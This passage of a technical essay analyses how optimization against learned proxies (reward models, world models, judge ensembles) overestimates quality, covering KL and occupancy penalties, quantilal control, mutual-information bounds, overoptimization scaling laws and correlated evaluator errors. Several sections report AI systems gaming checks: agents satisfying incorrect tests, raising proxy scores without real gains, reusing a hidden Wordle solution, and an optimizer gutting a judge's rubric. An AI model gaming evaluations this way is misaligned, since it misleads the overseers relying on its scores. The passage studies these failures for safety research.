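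An agent that edits files or calls tools affects what it sees next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ for such agents, because tools respond unpredictably and many sequences of actions can lead to the same state. The total KL divergences differ when the state is the condition of the outside world, such as the contents of a database, since thousands of different transcripts can end with the same table deleted. If the state is the entire transcript, the totals do not differ even if tools respond unpredictably, because the environment's probabilities cancel, as they do in the product of density ratios. A penalty on tokens applies even to harmless changes in wording, while a small average divergence can still accompany a large rise in the chance of deletion.

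Published comparisons of the two penalties on multi-turn language agents are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) argues for occupancy constraints because they steer an agent back towards an expert's path after a mistake. Other work documents the shift in states. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) points out that training on conversations from the base policy leaves a model unprepared for the conversations it creates itself, so its method generates new ones from the current policy. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) notes that for a coding agent, the shift affects both the code and the whole history, including the agent's earlier reasoning. To address this, the student model starts a task and an expert takes over at a random turn.

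Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove how the cost of this shift can grow when training updates an agent. An estimate based on the old policy's histories can overstate the gain from an update by at most

2A · T(T + 1) · α²

The run has T + 1 turns, A limits how much one turn can change the expected reward, and α is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies at any turn. With A = 1 and α = 1%, the correction is 0.018 for 10 turns and 1.98 for 100. If the task reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound for 100 turns guarantees nothing. *SAT* (2026), a paper on training several language models jointly, gives a discounted counterpart of the correction, which grows with 1/(1 − γ)² even when a KL cap holds in every state.

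Ren and colleagues also found that, in a search agent's training run, differences between turns made up a median of 89.5% of the variation in estimated value within a trajectory. Their method, which weights each update by the probability ratio of a complete turn, beat strong baselines on search, tool-use and automation tasks. But the method compares each policy with its predecessor, so their experiments do not test whether an occupancy penalty would keep an agent near a fixed base policy.

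### Quantilal control

Kosoy's extension of quantilizers limits the occupancy measure directly. It applies to a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. Each state has a visible reward R(s) and a hidden, nonnegative penalty. The agent knows only that the penalty's discounted average under the base policy is at most 1. A policy is quantilal if it maximizes the worst-case value of the reward minus η times the penalty, where η sets the penalty's weight.

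The worst case has a simple form. An adversary would place the entire penalty on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor, so the guaranteed value is

average of R under the new policy − η · (largest value of μ(s)/μ_base(s))

The largest ratio is e raised to the max-divergence between the occupancy measures, which are taken here over states alone. In the four-state example, this ratio is 16.7/12.5, or 1.33, so skipping doses twice as often can raise a penalty of this kind by at most a third. In the glucose walk, the ratio for very high levels would be far larger, although the bias at each step is smaller.

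An ordinary quantilizer samples from the top fraction of its options, but a quantilal policy can't be constructed this way because there may be no policy that produces the ideal mix of states. Kosoy showed that linear programming can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time. With geometric discounting, the policy needs to consider only the current state, though it may have to randomize its actions.

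The method assumes that harm is a sum of penalties, one for each moment spent in each state, and the bounds of Laidlaw and colleagues make the same assumption about reward. This assumption leaves out harms that depend on history. For example, one controller might leave every patient with dangerous glucose levels 1% of the time, while another leaves 1% of patients with dangerous levels all the time. The occupancy measures are the same, but the second controller could do much more damage if long exposure is more harmful than brief exposure. Taylor's trading program is a more extreme case, because no individual trade has a penalty.

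Adding the history to the state restores the guarantee but greatly increases the number of states. The guarantee is polynomial in that number, and the 40-step planner with two options per step has about a trillion complete histories. The largest density ratio can again reach 2⁴⁰. A short summary of the history, such as the hours a patient has spent above a threshold, would add far fewer states, but its designer has to know in advance which parts of the history matter.

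### How errors grow with the length of a run

Kosoy's algorithm needs the environment's exact probabilities, whereas a real planner usually has only a learned world model. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits the damage from small errors in such a model. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that the model's prediction of the next state is always within total variation distance ε of the truth. Over H steps, the predicted and actual total rewards of any policy then differ by at most

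ε · [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = ε · H(H − 1)/2

Each term accounts for one wrong transition, which has a probability of at most ε and can affect the reward of every later step. With ε = 0.1%, the total is at most 0.78 out of a possible 40 over 40 steps, but the bound rises to nearly 500 out of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 steps. With a discount factor γ, the bound is γε/(1 − γ)².

The lemma requires the model to be accurate in the states that the new policy visits, but the model's data may come from the base policy. Limiting the ratio of state-action occupancy measures also helps here. If no state-action pair becomes more than three times as common, the model's average error under the new policy is at most three times its average error under the base policy.

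A system that imitates an expert has a similar problem. It may make a mistake, enter a state that the expert never visited, and keep making mistakes because it has no examples to follow there. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the imitator errs at a rate of ε in the expert's own states, its total loss over a run of H steps can grow in proportion to εH², so doubling the length of the run can quadruple the loss. If the expert also labels the states that the imitator reaches, and a single mistake is easy to recover from, the loss grows linearly with H.

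Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the dependence on length can disappear altogether. They study imitators that learn from n complete demonstrations by minimizing the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. If the expert is deterministic, the imitator's expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R · ln(2N/δ)/n

R is the range of the total reward, and N is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the loss is at most 1.5% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

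The proof treats each run as a whole. As long as the imitator has agreed with the expert at every step, it is on a path the expert could have taken, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. The imitator's unfamiliar states therefore add no extra loss. The quadratic result assumes a fixed error rate per step as runs get longer. Here, training controls the error over a whole run, so longer runs need not mean a larger total error.

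The result requires that the range of the total reward not grow with the length of the run. If every step can earn up to 1, the bound grows linearly. The candidate policies must also include the expert's, and their number must not grow with length, which is plausible when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as in a transformer. If the expert's choices are partly random, error falls more slowly as demonstrations are added, and if every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not increase the loss. Results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

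The bound covers mistakes left over from imitation, not deviations that an agent selects because they raise a proxy. It also requires the candidates to include the expert, which is hard to satisfy when the expert is a person. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when no candidate matches the expert exactly. They measured an imitator's error as a multiple of the best candidate's error, and proved that for next-token prediction this multiple grows with the length of the sequence. A more robust version of next-token prediction can limit the growth to roughly linear, but no objective of the same type can do better. Other methods could avoid the growth in principle, but they would need more computation.

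## Choosing repeatedly against one fixed model

A learned reward model or world model keeps the same errors until someone changes it. A system that chooses against it many times can learn where those errors are, because every accepted or rejected proposal reveals something about them.

Suppose a plan consists of 40 settings, each either on or off, and none of them affects the real outcome. Each setting raises the proxy score slightly in one position and lowers it in the other, so a random plan's score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The system starts from a random plan, changes a different setting each round, and keeps the change if the score rises. Each round chooses between two options, which is one bit of selection. After 40 rounds, the system has found the highest-scoring of all 2⁴⁰ plans, about a trillion, and that plan's score is on average 5.0σ too high.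 Taking the best of 40 random plans would give an average overestimate of about 2.1σ.

### The mutual-information bound

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the overestimate for any method of selection. The bound uses mutual information, I, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the errors. It is the KL divergence between the distribution of errors once the choice is known and their ordinary distribution, averaged over the possible choices. If the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

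expected overestimate of the selected option ≤ σ√(2I)

with I in nats. Under the limit of σ√(2·KL) given earlier for such tails, raising the average error by Δ takes a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). Averaged over the possible choices, this means that I is at least the average of Δ²/(2σ²). The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the average Δ is at most σ√(2I).

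When a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good options, each is equally likely to be picked, and the choice carries ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of information. The bound is then 3.7σ, while the true average for independent normal errors is 3.2σ. Picking at random from the top fraction q, as a quantilizer does, lowers the bound to σ√(2 ln(1/q)), or 1.2σ for q = 1/2. The choice also carries less information if one option is much better than the rest, because the system then picks it whatever the errors are.

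A KL budget also limits the overestimate. As long as the base distribution does not depend on the proxy's errors, the mutual information I cannot exceed the system's average KL divergence from that distribution.

### Forty rounds of one bit

By the chain rule for mutual information, the total after several rounds is at most the sum of the information each answer adds, given the answers before it. Forty yes-or-no answers therefore provide at most 40 bits, or 27.7 nats, which gives a bound of 7.4σ. The plan with 40 settings uses all 40 bits and reaches 5.0σ.

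The bound grows more slowly than the information because the divergence needed to shift an average grows with the square of the shift. Doubling the bound to 14.9σ takes four times as many rounds, 160 in all.

This square root applies to one final choice. If the system acts on its current plan after every round, the overestimates add up. The bound after round t is 1.18σ√t, and these bounds sum to 202σ over 40 rounds. If each round had a new set of errors, the sum would be only 47σ.

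An exact score can reveal more than one bit, but adding noise reduces that amount. If the errors and the noise are normal with equal variance, each score reveals at most 0.35 nats, or half a bit. Russo and Zou show that if the noise grows gradually over k queries, the typical error grows no faster than k^(1/4), whereas without noise it can grow as √k. They also suggest setting a limit on the total information revealed in advance and stopping when the queries reach it, much as a privacy filter does.

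Heavier tails weaken the guarantee. If the tails shrink only exponentially, at a rate set by a parameter b, the bound on the overestimate becomes bI + σ²/(2b), which grows linearly with the information. With b = σ, the bound at 40 bits is about 28σ. With still heavier tails, the growth can be exponential. If errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, for example, the highest of 2²⁰ independent errors averages about 140 and the highest of 2⁴⁰ about 14,000, so doubling the information from 20 to 40 bits multiplies the overestimate by about 100.

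### True quality under continued optimization

Heavy optimization can also lower true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The team used its preferences to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

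- **Best-of-n sampling:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The whole gain disappears when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak under the first formula, or 7.4 times under the second. The team chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and that formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

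The early rise in proportion to √KL fits Russo and Zou's bound, but normally distributed errors that are independent of quality would not cause the later fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which a high score is weaker evidence of quality.

These curves do not give one KL limit for all methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, partly because its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

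Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of feedback can support optimization. In their model, the true qualities of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation s. A policy has a KL budget of K nats and learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Its true gain is at most

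s√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit is the usual one on divergence. The second exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support at most 13.3 nats of useful divergence, while keeping the better half at each of 40 steps uses 27.7 nats.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). A formula based on √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range, explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

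### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new feedback on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted that covering the same total distance d in k rounds would add β · d · ln k to the gold score, if the coefficients stayed constant and the distances from each round added linearly. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four.

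*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four such rounds, with eight random seeds for most methods. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences, while the policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and most of the improvement came in the first three. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores even at high divergence.

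Restarting the policy mattered, as did retraining the reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policies' loss of randomness, which left them little room to change. Blending the old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting is safer but discards useful progress.

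### Feedback loops after training

A language model can exploit a proxy without any change to its weights, because earlier attempts and scores stay in its context. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. In 2024, Pan and colleagues studied it by examining the harmful side effects of feedback loops. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested a simpler loop, in which one model wrote an essay, then repeatedly graded and revised it. The model's grades diverged from those of human readers, although both used the same criteria.

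Later work found similar problems in programming. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models incorrect test results while the models were revising programs. Both open-weight and proprietary models sometimes abandoned correct programs to satisfy the incorrect tests. In one example, the first program passed all 16 hidden tests, and the revised one failed most of them. Training on examples with misleading feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

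In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report results for agents that repeatedly optimize code. On KernelBench, which covers speeding up graphics-chip code, 73.8% of optimizations raised the proxy score without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design, 46.8% did.

An exploit also remains available once an agent has found it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game. They kept a memory between games and could find a hidden copy of the solution. Three models often played several games before first using the copy, but almost always used it again afterward. Two other models never used it.

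A search can exploit flaws in an evaluation without any intent to cheat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote the instructions of a judge model, which rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The evaluation program then filled in a 3 every time, which was close to the human average. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program accepted the placeholder.

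### Why reused test sets held up better

Machine-learning researchers have long worried that reusing a test set would have the same effect. For about a decade, they compared image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images by the original procedures and retested the models. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

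The pattern of the drops is evidence against overfitting to the test images. If later models had improved by overfitting to the old images, their gains would be smaller on new ones. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder, but they could not rule out overfitting that contributed equally to every model's drop.

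The mutual-information bound helps explain why reuse did so little harm. With 10,000 test images, σ is at most 0.5 percentage points, so picking the best of 1,000 models fixed in advance can overstate accuracy by at most 1.9 points. If researchers instead used each result to choose the next model, and each result revealed one bit, the bound for 1,000 models would be 19 points. Actual research probably stayed far below this worst case. If a result matters only when it beats the record, and 5% of submissions do, each result carries about 0.29 bits and the bound falls to 10 points. Researchers also tried similar models, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that this similarity gave further protection. They were also trying to build better classifiers rather than searching for combinations of labels that happened to match the test set.

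In optimization against a reward model, the model's error on a single reply does not average out over thousands of examples. The optimizer can also obtain thousands of exact scores and move directly towards whatever raises them.

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers from two models, lies between these cases. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let some companies test many private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

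In an experiment, the team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 points, which suggests a σ of about 10. With that σ, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Choosing among 27 versions uses at most 3.3 nats, far less than a long optimization run, but σ is large compared with the gaps between competing models.

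Private testing also gives companies more of the leaderboard's data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

### When the count can start again

The information count returns to zero when an evaluator's errors are independent of everything that shaped the choice. In the example with 40 settings, a new, independent model's score for the final plan would be right on average. New data, or data the developer set aside at the start, can serve the same purpose. But the new score only corrects the estimate. The plan was still chosen using scores that contained the old errors, so the developer has to be willing to reject it.

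A new count begins once the new evaluator influences choices. Picking the best of eight finished candidates on a held-out test set uses up to 2.1 nats and allows an overestimate of 2.0σ. If the developer then uses the results to change the candidates and tests them again, the information adds up as before. Wahi therefore keeps some test cases frozen and hidden from the models that propose changes. The system also includes cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

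Retraining a reward model only partly resets the accumulated optimization pressure. The new model may share some of the old one's errors, and a policy that continues from the previous round keeps behaviour it learned because of those errors. Resetting the reference model for a KL penalty does not reset the accumulated pressure at all, because the proxy stays the same. Clearing an agent's memory removes an exploit it learned in context, but the agent could find it again.

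Singh and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards publish every score and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. If the versions were identical copies, testing three instead of 27 would cut the average overestimate by more than half. A company that could keep submitting new sets of three would still gain from each set, unless the leaderboard also published the scores of the versions the company dropped.

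## Shared errors and independent errors

A new evaluator resets the information count only if its errors are independent of the old one's, and complete independence is rare. If a trading program makes 100 trades, its forecast errors are independent when each has its own cause, such as a news story that affects a single stock. The forecasts share an error when they all come from one model that always underestimates the cost of selling quickly. Even if the firm uses a different model for each trade, the errors may still overlap, because developers often train models on similar data by similar methods.

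### How correlation changes the total

A decision's shortfall is the amount by which its outcome falls below the prediction. Suppose each shortfall has standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the total over T decisions is the sum of T variances of σ² and T(T − 1) covariances of ρσ². The standard deviation of the total is therefore

σ√(T(1 + (T − 1)ρ))

For 100 decisions, the standard deviation of the total error is 10σ at ρ = 0, about 71σ at ρ = 0.5 and 100σ at ρ = 1. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from 10σ to about 14σ, because the variance of the total is the sum of 100 variances and 9,900 covariances.

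This formula gives the spread around the average, but selection also moves the average. If the program picks the better-looking of two equally good trades, and their forecasts have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the chosen trade falls short of its forecast by 0.56σ on average. Over 100 trades, the shortfall averages 56σ in total, whatever the correlation between trades. Making more trades does not reduce the average shortfall per trade.

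Correlation determines how far a run's total is likely to be from that average. If every trade has new errors, the total is 56σ with a standard deviation of about 8σ, so the firm could predict the loss and allow for it. If the same two errors apply to all 100 trades, the standard deviation is about 83σ. A firm that can absorb a total shortfall of 100σ then fails 29% of the time, compared with less than once in a million runs when the errors are new.

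### Finding a flaw once

Suppose a proxy greatly overrates one option in a million. A system that makes 1,000 decisions by sampling from the base distribution will choose an overrated option 0.001 times on average, whether the proxy overrates the same option every time or a different one.

Now suppose the system scores 1,000 random options before each decision and picks the one with the highest score. If the overrated option changes every time, the system finds it in about one of every 1,000 decisions. If the option stays the same and the system remembers it, finding it takes just as long, but the system can then use it in every later decision. On average, the system picks this fixed option in 368 of the first 1,000 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, it picks an overrated option an average of 10 times if the option changes and about 9,000 times if it stays the same.

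A cap on each decision's density ratio prevents this kind of reuse, since a cap of 2 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million option to at most two in a million. The cap gives much less protection against a common flaw. If the proxy overrates a feature that half of all ordinary options have, a system that picks from the half the proxy scores highest may choose an option with that feature every time.

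For joint costs, a shared error works like the earlier coin toss that made all 40 choices risky or all 40 safe. If a single error decides the 40-step planner's ranking at every step, the proxy has a 50% chance of always favouring the harmful option, even if the error is unrelated to the harm. If it does, the planner completes the harmful sequence in every run.

### Averaging several models

A common remedy is to score each option with several models and average the results. Dividing the spread of the total by the number of models, J, gives the spread of the average error:

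σ√((1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J)

As the number of models J grows, the error falls towards σ√ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.4, five models reduce the error to 0.72σ, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.63σ.

The error rate of a majority vote has a similar floor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for models that each have error rate e and whose underlying errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Even with infinitely many models, the vote errs at rate Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e = 20% and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 12%.

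*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds how much selection can exploit the error that remains. The bound has the same form as Russo and Zou's, but uses the spread of the average error instead of σ. When that spread is at its floor of σ√ρ, a system can use 1/ρ times as many nats of selection before the bound reaches the same value. With ρ = 0.4, a planner that keeps the better half at each step would reach that value after 100 steps instead of 40.

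Developers cannot detect a shared error by checking whether the judge models disagree. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, they give the same scores that accurate judges would give if long answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases.

Some developers use the lowest of the models' scores instead of the average. This prevents an overestimate as long as at least one model does not overrate the option. But if each model's error consists of a shared part and a part of its own, the lowest score still contains the whole shared part, as do the mean and the median. Using the lowest score therefore penalizes options that the models disagree about, but not options that they all overrate equally.

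### Reward-model ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger "gold" model supplied the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In some runs, the team mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

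With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the data contained mislabelled comparisons. With mislabelled data, optimizing the ensemble's average score eventually lowered the gold score, but optimizing its lowest score or its average with a penalty for disagreement did not. In reinforcement learning, these two pessimistic rules prevented overoptimization when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its final performance.

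Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to produce 25 reward models. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, a single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning and 90% with five that differed in pretraining.

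Even the models with different pretraining shared errors. About 8% of the responses in a chat assistant's preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of its responses after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves outputs far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

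Some of these errors may come from the base model. *SteerRM* (2026) identified internal features linked to text formatting in one reward model, then suppressed the same features in five others built on the same base. This reduced formatting bias in all five, though it also removed signals that some of them used to judge clarity.

Using models from different developers does not solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics, rewarding it with the average judgment of four evaluators from different model families. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the answer was wrong. In a similar run with a single evaluator, giving that evaluator the correct answer for 1%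 of problems largely prevented the collapse.

Later findings also conflict on how best to combine scores. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) favours taking the lowest score, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found this generally worse than the alternatives. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining five judges' scores on mathematics problems, and none clearly selected better answers than the plain average. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems, so the test could have missed modest differences.

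*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar responses, whether or not the evaluators agree about them. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network is trained on familiar data to predict the outputs of a second, randomly initialized network. Large prediction errors then signal that a response is unfamiliar. The paper proves that the penalty improves on best-of-n in a simplified setting. It could catch shared errors far from the training data, but it would also discourage good responses that are unusual.

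### How similar language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

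*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. It also found that language models give higher marks to models whose errors resemble their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%).

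Similar errors make a panel of judges less useful than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the averaging formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6. The panel's majority vote was correct 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

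Sampling one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that people can only guess roughly. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and right on average for each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate made the answers much more alike but barely more accurate. The correlation of errors between different models was 0.6 to 0.7 on robust measures.

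### Many decision makers, one algorithm

Shared errors can also make a group's decisions worse when everyone switches to the same, more accurate tool. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. They prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, some algorithms are accurate enough that both firms prefer to use them, even though the firms would hire better people if both used their own evaluators.

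For example, suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and last otherwise, and the two evaluators err independently. The algorithm ranks the candidate first 80% of the time and last otherwise. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
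|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the chance that one of them hires the outstanding candidate is 80%, compared with 84% with two independent evaluators, because both firms miss the candidate whenever the algorithm does.

The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds it in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Some applicants can still fare badly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language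 model, about 20% received none, though some may have been poor matches.

These models measure average quality and access to jobs. Some harms require many similar decisions, and separate deployments can cause them by exploiting the same flaw, even without coordinating.

### Measuring errors where the optimizer goes

Most of these correlations were measured on fixed test questions. An optimizer instead selects for whatever the models overrate, and the models' errors may be much more similar in those cases.

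Suppose 100 models score outputs that are all equally good. On 99% of ordinary outputs, the models' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. On the other 1%, every model overrates the output by 3. On ordinary test data, the correlation between any two models' errors would be only 0.08, and by the averaging formula, using all 100 models should reduce the error by about 70%. But if a system picks the best of 300 outputs, the average overestimate is 3.1 with one model and 2.9 with 100. Averaging removes the models' separate errors, so the system picks an output with the shared flaw 95% of the time, up from 64% with one model.

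Correlations between pairs of models also cannot show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each err half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three never err together if the number that err is always zero or two, but they err together a quarter of the time if it is always one or three.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 recent models all failed on the same problem. All of them missed 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen found almost no joint failure on multiple-choice science questions, but when models had to answer 79 of the same questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on ten. Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure because at least one model is likely to guess correctly.

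A developer can get more relevant evidence by running the optimizer at the strength intended for deployment and checking a sample of the outputs it selects against trusted scores from people, programs or real outcomes. Repeating the test at several strengths would show whether the shared error grows with selection. The developer should measure the average error as well as the correlation. If every selected output has the same flaw, all the models may overrate them by the same amount. Correlation would not detect this because it only measures variation around the average.

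The test should optimize against the same combination of models that the deployed system will use. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about outputs after a policy had trained against one of them. That policy could exploit errors that only one model had, whereas training against the average favors errors the models share more than errors unique to one. A large sample of ordinary outputs is a poor substitute for this test, because a set of 10,000 would probably miss a flaw that affects one output in a million, while 20 rounds of keeping the better half select strongly enough to find it.

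The trusted scores may contain errors too. If a developer uses another language model as the standard, the standard's mistakes enter every model's measured error and look like a shared flaw. Afrin and Shihab propose using two standards whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. The developer measures one model's error against one standard and another model's error against the other, then calculates the covariance between the two measured errors. The standards' errors cancel on average, leaving the covariance between the models' actual errors.

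This worked in simulations, but independent standards are hard to find. Scores from two candidate judges, from different model families, had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even with a program that checked the mathematics answers exactly, 80 pairs of answers were too few for a useful guarantee. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

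## Accounting rules from differential privacy

The logarithms of density ratios can partly cancel over a long run, as independent errors do, whereas shared errors add up in full. If some choices in a run raise the total and others lower it, the total usually stays far below the sum of the caps on each choice. Researchers in differential privacy have worked out when this happens, how far below that sum the total stays, and what goes wrong if someone watches the total while deciding how much more to add to it.

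### The guarantee

Differential privacy compares the results of the same randomized analysis on two datasets that differ only in one person's record. The analysis is ε-differentially private if no output is more than exp(ε) times as likely with one dataset as with the other. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of this likelihood ratio, so ε caps the max-divergence in both directions.

A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small slack δ. For every set S of outputs,

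P(S with the first dataset) ≤ exp(ε) · P(S with the second dataset) + δ

The slack δ permits a very large privacy loss, as long as it is very rare. *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, 2010) treats ε as a moderately small constant and δ as "cryptographically small".

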